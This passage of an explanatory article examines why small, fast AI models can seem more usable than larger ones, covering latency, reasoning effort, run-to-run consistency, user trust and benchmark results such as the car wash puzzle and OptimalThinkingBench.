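# Why fast, small AI models can feel more usable than larger ones: reliability, waiting time and user trust

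## What it means for an assistant to be reliable, fast and usable

AI assistants run on large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece. Most companies that make these models sell several, and the user has to pick one. If someone wants a list of twelve wedding guests in alphabetical order by surname, one model might return it in two seconds, while another that scores higher on published tests might write out its working for a minute first. A person in a hurry will choose the faster model, and some people will call it the better assistant. Whether they are right depends on how often each model sorts such a list correctly, how much the minute's wait matters to the user, and how well the user can tell a good answer from a bad one.

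Sorting the list is a trivial task because most adults can do it correctly in a few minutes without help. A complex task needs expert knowledge or many steps that depend on each other, like finding out why a large program crashes. An assistant is usable for either kind of task to the extent that a person gets an answer good enough to act on without too much waiting or checking.

### Size, reasoning and serving speed

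People who call a model "small and fast" run together three properties that can vary separately.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training and uses to compute each token. Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes, which *Benchmarking Methodology*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, defines as numerical representations of words and characters. More parameters usually mean more arithmetic and more data to move for every token. Er (2026), writing for the chip maker Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, explains that larger models have tended to respond more slowly for this reason. The total number of parameters can still mislead, because some models use only a fraction of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 has 1.6 trillion parameters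 but uses only 49 billion for any one token.

A reasoning model writes out its working, called reasoning, before it answers. Developers can often set how much reasoning they want. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, for example, has settings for none, low, high and max. The setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Meta AI Research's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) plots scores from 9 November 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model from Anthropic. On a composite of difficult tests, Haiku scored 24.6 at medium effort and 36.2 at maximum effort, while the average cost per task rose from 9 cents to 41 cents.

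Serving speed is how many tokens per second the hardware and its software deliver. In August 2026 Er reported up to 750 tokens per second for OpenAI's large GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, a figure from Cerebras itself. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same large models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, at up to 2.5 times their normal speed for a higher price. The small Haiku models do not have this option.

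The wait for a complete answer is roughly the time before the first token arrives, plus the number of reasoning and answer tokens divided by the serving speed. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), at three hosting companies, with reasoning effort set to high. The hosts delivered 96, 134 and 180 tokens a second, and a 500-token answer took about 27, 19 and 15 seconds. These figures imply about 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer. Without that reasoning, the slowest host would have finished in about six seconds, compared with 15 for the fastest host with reasoning. At 750 tokens a second, all 2,500 reasoning and answer tokens would take a little over three seconds. A large model can therefore answer quickly, and a small one can take minutes if it generates enough reasoning tokens.

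A fast model is one that answers within a few seconds, whatever the reason. Users seldom know the reason, because companies rarely publish parameter counts for closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* charts size only for open-weight models. People who call a closed model small are often guessing from its price and speed.

### Accuracy, consistency and waiting time

Average accuracy is the share of tasks that a model gets right. An assistant that sorts 80 out of 100 guest lists correctly has an accuracy of 80%. Most published scores are averages of this kind, and they don't show whether a model would get the same task right every time, which matters to users.

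Two assistants can be equally accurate but differ in consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again. Suppose assistant A always sorts eight of ten guest lists correctly and always gets the other two wrong, while assistant B sorts each of the ten correctly four times out of five. Both are 80% accurate, but A's user can learn which lists to sort by hand, while B's user has to check all of them every time.

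Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, take the share of successful runs, *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². The average over all tasks is the model's outcome consistency. It equals 1 when each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds half the time. Assistant A scores 1 and assistant B scores 0.36. A model that fails every run also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

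Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, using tools over many steps. Each attempted 165 research-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. Outcome consistency across the five attempts was low for every model. The researchers had switched off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, but small rounding differences and changes in server load can still make a model respond differently to identical requests.

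Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. This gives some support to people who find small models more dependable, but they may mean more than consistency. Larger models generally handled reworded instructions and tool failures better, and reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without reasoning. The tasks were also demanding, and a model that gives inconsistent results on a disputed airline refund may still be reliable at simpler work, such as sorting a guest list.

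Waiting time also needs more than one measure. Latency is the time from the request to the complete response, while time to first token is the time until the first piece of the response appears. If the first surname in the sorted list appears after one second and the list is complete after eight, the time to first token is one second and the latency is eight. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft circulated through the internet's main standards body, notes that total latency grows with the length of the answer and therefore asks testers to control for length when they compare systems. Without that control, a model that writes long answers can look slow even on fast hardware.

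When a model reasons before answering, the first token may be part of the reasoning rather than the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore adds a time to first answer token, which includes the time spent reasoning. In the Muse Glimmer figures, the host with the shortest time to first token, 0.7 seconds, also took the longest to finish.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

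Whether people find an assistant usable depends not only on its accuracy and latency but also on what they believe about it and what they then do. Research on automation has long distinguished the belief from the behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. It defines trust as the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For example, a user trusts the fast model if they believe it will sort the guest list correctly, and relies on it when they paste the result into the seating plan unread.

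Trust encourages people to rely on a system, but other factors also affect whether they use it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system but may not use it because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The same could easily happen with a slow assistant: users might open a faster one even if they think the slow one is more accurate. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but used AI more, partly because nobody would judge them for asking. One student, who knew that AI makes things up, said, "I use it way more than I probably should." *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

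Usage records and surveys measure different things. If a company's records showed that people choose the fast model nine times out of ten, that alone would not establish that they think its answers are better. Likewise, a survey in which people rate the slow model higher would not predict which one they use.

Calibration is the match between how reliable people think a system is and how reliable it is. A user who expects nine sorted lists in ten to be right, from a model that gets nine in ten right, is well calibrated. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust is the opposite error, and they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. They also describe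 poor resolution, in which a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. A person with poor resolution would trust two models about equally even if one made far more mistakes. (Engineers also use "calibration" for the match between a model's own stated confidence and its success rate. Here the word refers to people.)

### A cheap model and its larger sibling

Two recent Meta models show how large the differences currently are. Meta AI Research's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the Wonder series on 12 October 2026 as the company's most capable. Muse Ember followed on 9 November, and Meta calls it its smallest and most efficient model. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted combination of nine tests, Ember scored 36 and Wonder 44, and Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). The response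 times below come from Artificial Analysis' continually updated page *Meta*, as it stood in late November 2026.

| Model and reasoning effort | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Time to first answer token | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember, extra high | 34 | $0.12 | 4.7 s | 3.5 min |
| Muse Ember, max | 36 | $0.14 | 6.7 s | 4.2 min |
| Muse Wonder, high | 41 | $4.56 | 13.9 s | 12.9 min |
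| Muse Wonder, max | 44 | $6.95 | 27.0 s | 18.0 min |

At maximum effort, Wonder's answer takes four times as long to start as Ember's. Size is only part of the reason, because lowering Wonder's effort from max to high roughly halves the wait without changing the model. It also lowers the score by three points. Wonder costs fifty times as much per task, but Meta's prices per token differ by a factor of 10.7 at most, on a standard mix of input and output. Wonder must therefore also use more tokens or a more expensive mix of them.

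The eight-point gap is an average over very uneven results. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of business software workflows, Artificial Analysis found Ember tied with Wonder at 68.1%. Meta's launch post gives Ember 37.8 on a test of the same name, perhaps under a stricter scoring rule, so the tie may depend on how the test is scored. Ember is weak on factual recall. On a test of it, Ember answered 21.1% of the questions correctly and gave no answer to 64%. Withholding answers so often kept its rate of invented answers to half that of Claude Haiku 5.5, but a user who wanted a fact would have gone without one most of the time.

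None of these numbers comes from a task like the guest list. The index covers work such as software engineering, research-level physics and long professional documents. The response times come from multi-step agent sessions and from single requests of about 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, while a guest list would need perhaps a hundred. Artificial Analysis also calculates the time per task from token counts and serving speed rather than timing the test runs. The comparison shows that a model can be much faster and cheaper while scoring only modestly lower, but not whether its results would be any worse for the user with the guest list.

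### Three claims inside one preference

The idea that a fast, small model can be the more usable one contains three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One claim is that larger models lose their advantage on trivial tasks. Small and large models may both be near-perfect on these tasks already. Or the larger model may do worse, because its abilities are jagged (strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones) or because it overthinks, reasoning past the point where reasoning helps. To test the claim, researchers have to give models of different sizes the same trivial tasks, repeat each task several times, and hold the amount of reasoning fixed so that they can separate its effect from that of size. If the claim holds, even a perfectly informed user should choose a model that answers in two seconds for a trivial task like a guest list. Routing software, which chooses a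 model for each request, could safely do the same for the user.

Another claim is that waiting does more than annoy people. They may also ask fewer follow-up questions, lose the thread of their work, or stop checking. A study can test this by keeping the answers identical and changing only the delay. If waiting does have these effects, but larger models still do better on trivial tasks, users have to choose between speed and better answers. The right choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A misread dose on a medicine label can do more harm than a misplaced surname on a seating plan, which is easy to fix.

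The last claim is that users misjudge quality. Measured quality is performance scored against correct answers, tests or recorded outcomes. Perceived quality is how good users think a model is, as shown by their words or actions. To test for a gap, researchers need both measures for the same answers. If this were the only claim to hold, the preference for fast models would be a mistake. Users may also overrate a slow model if they read a long pause as a sign of care.

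## Why models that solve hard problems still fail easy ones

Choosing the higher-scoring model for an easy task makes sense only if success on hard tasks carries over to easy ones. It usually does for people, since someone who can do long division can nearly always add. Language models follow this pattern less closely, and studies from 2024 to 2026 measured by how much. Some compared small models with large ones.

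### Errors at every level of difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared models of several sizes from each of three families: OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA and the openly released BLOOM. Some of the models had extra training to follow instructions. The tasks ranged from trivial to very hard and included addition, anagrams and science questions. The researchers ranked the tasks by features that make them hard for people, such as the number of digits to carry in a sum.

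Difficulty concordance is how closely a model's errors follow what people find difficult. The models did better on tasks that people find easier, but they made errors on even the easiest ones. A user therefore could not safely check only the long sums, for example, and trust the short ones.

Task avoidance is how often a model gives no real answer. Early models avoided many questions. The larger, instruction-trained ones answered far more, but many of the new answers looked sensible and were wrong. Prompting stability is how little a model's results change when someone rewords the question. It improved with size and training, though at every level of difficulty, results on some tasks still depended on the wording.

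According to the paper's abstract, scaling up models did not give users a safe zone of easy tasks. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, summarised it more broadly as finding that larger models become less reliable on simpler questions. The word "reliable" in the title is easy to misread, because a model can get more easy questions right than its predecessor and still leave the user without a safe zone.

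All these models are now obsolete. When the paper came out, Zhou and colleagues also published dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They called the examples anecdotal, and a collection of failures doesn't show how often the models fail. Avoidance has since returned in at least some models, including Muse Ember, which left most factual questions unanswered in November 2026.

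In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* Their benchmark, ConsisEval, pairs each question with a strictly harder one and measures how often a model that solves the harder question also solves the easier one. GPT-4 scored highest, at 92.2%, which means it failed about one in 13 of the easier questions after solving their harder partners.

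*Alice in Wonderland*, by Nezhurina and colleagues, tested leading models of the time on a single puzzle. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does each brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is a sister too. The models often got it wrong, and their success rates varied widely when the researchers changed only the numbers of brothers and sisters. This variation was better evidence of a weakness than the wrong answers alone, because a model that had worked out who was related to whom would have done equally well with any small numbers.

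### The car wash question

In February 2026 another one-line puzzle spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to a much larger group the same month. Wunderlich wrote for Opper, which sells access to many models as well as tools for improving their answers, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that models differ and need help. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why, with no other instructions. On one attempt, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time, and 33 never.

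The typical wrong answer was that walking such a short distance is quicker, cheaper and cleaner than driving. Some models came closer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was at home. Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving on its single attempt, but its reason was that walking burns food energy and so pollutes more than driving. It gave the same reason in the ten later runs but recommended walking each time.

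Most of the 53 models were consistent, with 33 always failing and five always passing. The other 15 pose a different problem for users because their answers varied. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, so someone who tried the question once would probably have concluded that it could handle it.

Many people also got the question wrong. When Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, gave 10,000 people the same two options, 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Wunderlich compared this with GPT-5's score of seven out of ten, but the two figures measure different things. Each person answered only once, so the human figure measures how many people got it right, not how often any one person would change their answer.

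The test did not show that small models are more reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, was right ten times out of ten, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times and GPT-5.2 never. But GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano also scored zero, as did every Claude model except Opus 4.6. In an undated poll on Opper's site, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave the wrong answer, walking. Flash Lite's success on this one question could have many causes, including a general tendency to recommend driving, which the test had no control question to rule out.

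### How distance outweighs the need for the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, added the control. They also looked behind the final answer, at the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. Seven open-weight models read a version of the question, followed by the word "Final:", and the researchers compared the probability of WALK with that of DRIVE as the next word. Their score is

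*s* = log *p*(WALK) − log *p*(DRIVE).

The score is zero when the two words are equally likely, positive when WALK is more likely and negative when DRIVE is. The score is logarithmic, so WALK is about nine times as likely as DRIVE at a score of 2.2 and about a million times as likely at 13.8.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that understood that the car must come along would give the car wash a negative score at every distance, whatever it did for coffee. None of the seven did this in the way that understanding would predict. The scores for the car wash fell with distance along nearly the same curve as the scores for coffee, only lower:

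*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + *δ*,

where *d* is the distance and *δ* is a roughly constant negative number. The need for the car counted as one consideration against walking, and a short distance could outweigh it.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which DRIVE wins for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
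| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Qwen3-32B was about 4,400 times as likely to answer WALK as DRIVE for coffee 10 metres away, and still about 130 times as likely for the car wash. The change of errand shifted the probabilities, but not enough to change the answer until the car wash was two kilometres away. The smaller Qwen3-8B switched at 200 metres, so larger models did not always switch at shorter distances.

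GPT-OSS-120B chose DRIVE at every distance, but its score still fell with distance, as the other models' scores did. It had hardly any preference for walking even when the errand was coffee next door, so a small effect from the constraint was enough to make it choose DRIVE. A test of accuracy alone would have made it look like the only model that understood the problem.

These scores relate a model's inputs to its outputs, and Li and colleagues make no claim about the computation in between. The scores also don't predict what a user will see. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving only once in ten tries when Wunderlich asked it to write out its reasoning. The direct measurement shows which answer a model favors before it writes anything, and the text it then writes can lead it to the opposite answer.

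### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model that always recommends driving will pass the car wash test but give bad advice about getting coffee. To catch this, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by only a word or two. In one pair, a person has to move either a couch, which is too heavy to carry on foot, or a lamp. Human raters had to agree that the change reversed the best choice. The researchers finalized the scenarios before showing them to any model, then asked ten models each question seven times in July 2026.

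Selectivity is how often a model takes the cautious option when the hidden constraint applies, minus how often it takes that option when the constraint is removed. A model that takes the cautious option only when the constraint applies, and every time it does, scores 1. A model that always takes the cautious option scores 0.

| Model | Cautious choice when the constraint applies | Cautious choice when it does not | Selectivity |
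|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually acted as if a constraint existed when none did. All ten models made this error more often than they missed a real constraint. It causes users needless trouble, such as hiring a van to move a lamp, and it won't show up in a test that contains only trick cases. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios went into the test.

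Model size again explains little. Qwen3-32B, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, did about as well as GPT-5.4. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of how erratic models' errors are, found that larger models were more erratic than smaller ones in several settings, but the pattern changed with the task.

The car wash question belongs to the hardest type for most models, in which an object has to be at the destination. On average, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on this type and at least 92% of the time on the others. The average fell to 46% when a car needed new tyres from a shop across the street. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on this type of question, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. By July 2026, some models could handle a short, two-option version of the problem, but others that scored well on difficult tests could not.

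### The rest of the prompt

The same model can pass or fail depending on the instructions that accompany the question. In a first study, Heejin Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered correctly without instructions, but did so in 17 of 20 attempts when a short prompt told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result. The task step makes the model write down the goal, a clean car, before it recommends anything.

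Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated this in March with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a follow-up run with the short prompt, the model was right in all 100 attempts. Jo then placed the same four steps inside a real interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long. With this longer prompt, the model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

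Jo blames instructions in the longer prompt that told the model to lead with specifics. A language model cannot revise what it has already written, so an early conclusion comes before the reasoning that might have corrected it. In one case the model began by recommending a walk and then correctly explained why the car had to be at the car wash. This explanation is plausible, but the two prompts also differed in length, persona and formatting rules, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of answering before reasoning.

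Instructions did little to fix the problem when Li and colleagues tested three of them on four models, using their paired scenarios. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions for success, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a clear improvement, and it raised selectivity by 0.04. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because the model began adding constraints that were not there. Jo's test could not have detected this side effect because it had no version of the question in which walking was right.

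Chatbot users usually don't see the company's instructions to the model or any changes to them. Two people who ask the same model the same question through different products can therefore get opposite answers without knowing why. GPT-5.2 failed all ten of Wunderlich's attempts, but in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll with a different set-up, it recommended driving and explained why.

### What newer models do

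No published rerun of the 53-model test appears to cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. A rerun would be hard to interpret, because a model that has read about the puzzle can get it right without being any better at similar puzzles. In a later poll on Opper's site, one model supported its answer by citing the published results, including the names of models that had passed.

*EnigmaForge* (2026), published in September, is a less familiar test of unstated problems that covers recent models. Models had to recover the facts of a story exactly and then take the action that the situation required. In one condition, nobody told them what the problem was. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80.1% of the time in that condition, the same as its overall rate, so being told the question gave it no advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered the facts better than every model but one, yet succeeded only 22.0%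 of the time and came fourteenth. Rebuilding a story's facts takes much more work than answering the car wash question, so these results aren't direct evidence about trivial tasks. They do show that current models can know the relevant facts and still fail to act on them unprompted.

### Pictures that need a second look

The widest gap between people and models on easy tasks is in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents ActiveVision, a set of 85 picture puzzles of 17 kinds. In one kind, the viewer counts the separate regions in an aerial photograph. In another, the viewer follows a tangled curve and lists the labels along it. The puzzles are easy for people. Three people got 96.1% right on average, taking about 34 seconds per puzzle.

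GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, solving nine of the 85 puzzles (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 solved three. No scores seem to be available for the models that have replaced them.

The puzzles are hard for models because they are hard to describe in words. Positions, outlines and paths are random, so a description such as "several red patches on the left" loses the detail that the answer depends on. A person can look back at the picture as often as necessary, but the models convert it into tokens only once. They could return to different parts of it while reasoning, but their errors suggest that they do this poorly. They counted too few objects, and undercounted by more as the number of objects grew. They also usually lost track of a path within the first step or two.

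More reasoning hardly helped. Going from no reasoning to the highest setting raised GPT-5.5's cost per puzzle almost a hundredfold, but its score rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. It also scored 2.4% when the researchers left out the picture. Letting the models write and run image-processing code helped much more. With code, Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the puzzles, at about 14 minutes and $7.63 per puzzle. The code often misread shadows and textures, and the model missed mistakes that were visible at a glance in its own marked-up image.

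Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster line of models, came second to GPT-5.5. It solved seven puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five, but with only 85 puzzles, a difference of two could easily be chance. The scores suggest that, as of mid-2026, a user who wants to know how many chairs are in a photograph of a crowded room is better off counting them than relying on any model. But the pictures were computer-generated and the puzzles deliberately awkward, so the scores do not apply to simpler questions, such as what a sign says.

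### Strength on long and difficult tasks

Over the same period, models also earned very high scores on complex tasks. OpenAI reported in its 2026 launch announcement that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where the player has to discover the goal and the rules.

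The second figure depends on the software around the model, much as the car wash answer depends on the prompt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% when the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The 99.9% came from a set-up that also preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests. That run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other, and used a lower effort setting.

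METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon to track how well models handle long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The best model in March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with answers that a program can check.

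A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. It will do better on shorter tasks, but the horizon does not measure how much better, so it does not show that the model can be trusted with them. Of two models with this horizon, one could fail one two-minute task in a thousand and the other one in twenty. For someone who mostly asks for two-minute tasks, that difference would matter far more than the horizon.

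The tasks are also largely software work, where a model can run a program and try again if it fails. The car wash question gives no such feedback when the answer is wrong, which may be part of the reason one system can finish a day's programming and still advise leaving the car at home.

### Whether these are trick questions

Many people object that puzzles like the car wash are weak evidence about ordinary use, because they became famous for models failing them. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* warns in its title that the challenge does not mean what readers think, and describes how sceptics seized on it as proof that AI is not very intelligent. *The Car Wash Test*, however, argues that the question contains no trick, because its wording is not misleading and anyone who makes the usual assumptions, such as that the car is with its owner, will get it right.

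The question is worded fairly, but it is an odd one to ask. People normally ask whether to walk only when walking is an option, so a listener may assume that the car is already at the car wash, or may not think about where the car is. More than a quarter of Rapidata's respondents chose walking.

The effect of selection is easier to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the famous car wash question wrong all ten times. But it was right 94% of the time on the 100 CORE-100 scenarios with a hidden constraint, which the researchers chose without looking at any model's answers. Anyone who judged it by the car wash question alone would have expected it to fail nearly all of them.

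*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounds them with numbers that encourage calculation. When a strong model spotted the problem in a draft, the procedure rewrote the draft to hide it better. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, refused the impossible task in 54.8% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 14.4%, although it had the highest selectivity on CORE-100. Wu and colleagues say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

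Their results still help show how models fail. Models often pointed out that a plan was impossible and then carried on with it. Others missed the problem but could explain it when the researchers asked about it without the distracting task. This fits the evidence from the distance experiments that models generally have the relevant knowledge, but that a prominent detail, such as a number, keeps them from using it.

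That suggests ordinary requests carry the most risk when the right answer depends on something the user has not mentioned, as practical advice often does, and a strong cue can pull the model away from it. In a larger set of everyday scenarios, Li and colleagues found that 14 models averaged 70.0% when the misleading cue was strong and 84.3% when it was weak. The models averaged 93.1% on work scenarios but 76.4% on shopping scenarios, partly because the two groups contained different types of constraint. However, all these scenarios had a hidden constraint, and most requests probably do not.

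Sorting a guest list differs from the car wash question because the prompt contains everything the model needs, and no tempting shortcut leads to a wrong answer. A model's result on the car wash question is therefore weak evidence of whether it will misplace a surname. The addition and anagram tasks from 2024 are closer to list-sorting, but they tested models that nobody would now choose. None of the later studies compared small and large models on a sample of real trivial requests.

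## What extra reasoning costs on simple questions and gains on hard ones

The effect of reasoning is easier to study than the effect of size, because researchers can ask the same model the same questions with reasoning on and off. Studies from 2025 and 2026 used questions ranging from unit conversions to competition mathematics.

### From tokens to seconds

Chat products usually hide most of a model's reasoning, so the user sees little more than a delay. If a model produces 1,000 hidden tokens at 100 tokens a second, the user waits ten seconds before the answer starts.

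According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6, which began reaching ChatGPT users on 7 October 2026, can start answering while it is still reasoning and add more later. Users can start reading sooner, though the full answer may take just as long.

### An easy set and a hard set

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on a set of easy questions and a set of hard ones to see whether any model used reasoning only on the questions that needed it.

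The easy set has 1,327 general questions from 72 fields and 133 problems from the two lowest levels of a standard mathematics test. A typical question is how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which does not reason before answering, wrote the general questions and their answers. The researchers then had it answer each question eight more times and kept the question only if all eight answers matched the original.

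For the hard set, the researchers began with 100 kinds of reasoning puzzle and four mathematics tests. They kept only those on which the very small Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning, beat the far larger Qwen3-235B, without it, by more than ten percentage points. This left eleven kinds of puzzle, including finding the shortest path through a maze, and two mathematics competitions.

These filters partly determine the result because they selected easy general questions that a model without reasoning could already answer, and hard ones where reasoning was already known to help. The benchmark measures how much models reason on each set and how much they gain from it, but not how often people ask either kind of question.

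On the easy set, a correct answer earns a full point if the model did no reasoning. The credit falls steadily as the reasoning gets longer, and reaches zero at 1,000 tokens. For *n* questions, the score works out as

*A* = (1/*n*) Σ *c* × max(0, 1 − *k*/1000),

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *k* is the number of reasoning tokens. On the hard set, the score *U* is simply accuracy, however long the model takes. The combined score is

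*F* = 2*AU* / (*A* + *U*),

which stays close to the lower of the two. Llama 4 Scout, which does not reason, scored 95.0 on the easy set and 10.6 on the hard one. An ordinary average would give it 52.8, but its combined score is 19.1.

| Model | Reasoning | Easy set: accuracy | Easy set: reasoning tokens | Wait at 100 tokens a second | Hard set: accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
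| Qwen3-1.7B | off | 89.0% | 0 | 0 s | 6.9% | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | on | 93.8% | 1,519 | 15 s | 29.2% | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 95.9% | 0 | 0 s | 14.0% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 98.1% | 1,588 | 16 s | 47.7% | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | off | 96.9% | 0 | 0 s | 18.9% | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | on | 98.3% | 1,632 | 16 s | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 97.4% | 0 | 0 s | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 99.3% | 706 | 7 s | 58.3% | 64.2 |
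| GPT-OSS-120B | on | 97.1% | 154 | 2 s | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| o3 | on | 97.5% | 235 | 2 s | 65.0% | 71.1 |

For the four models tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning added between 22 and 37 points on the hard set and between 1.4 and 4.8 on the easy set. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often overthink the simplest questions without doing any better, which slightly understates the gains they measured. Claude Sonnet 4's error rate on the easy set fell from 2.6% to 0.7%, and someone who cannot check the answers might think that worth a seven-second wait.

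The table also allows a rough estimate of the waiting needed to avoid one wrong answer. At 100 tokens a second, Qwen3-235B's reasoning adds about 19 minutes of waiting for each error avoided on the easy set, spread over some 70 questions, and about five minutes on the hard set. Sonnet 4 reasons less than half as long on easy questions, and its figures are about six minutes on the easy set and seven and a half on the hard set. So when a model keeps its reasoning short, a minute of waiting can avoid as many errors on easy questions as on hard ones. But the gains on the easy set are small, and mistakes in the machine-written answer key could account for part of them.

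OpenAI's o3 had the best combined score of the 33 models because it reasoned briefly on easy questions and at length on hard ones. Most of the other reasoning models wrote more than 1,300 tokens per easy question. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI scheduled o3's removal from ChatGPT for August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

The length of the reasoning often depended on superficial features of the question. Models reasoned longer when the answer was a number, even if the question asked for a simple fact. They also used about 42 more tokens for each irrelevant option researchers added to a multiple-choice question. Telling the Qwen3 models not to overthink shortened their reasoning on the easy set by 23% on average, with no loss of accuracy. The popular instruction to think step by step lengthened it by about 10%. In some of the wrong answers that the researchers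 read closely, the model had found the right answer early but abandoned it after further reasoning.

### Small models need reasoning most

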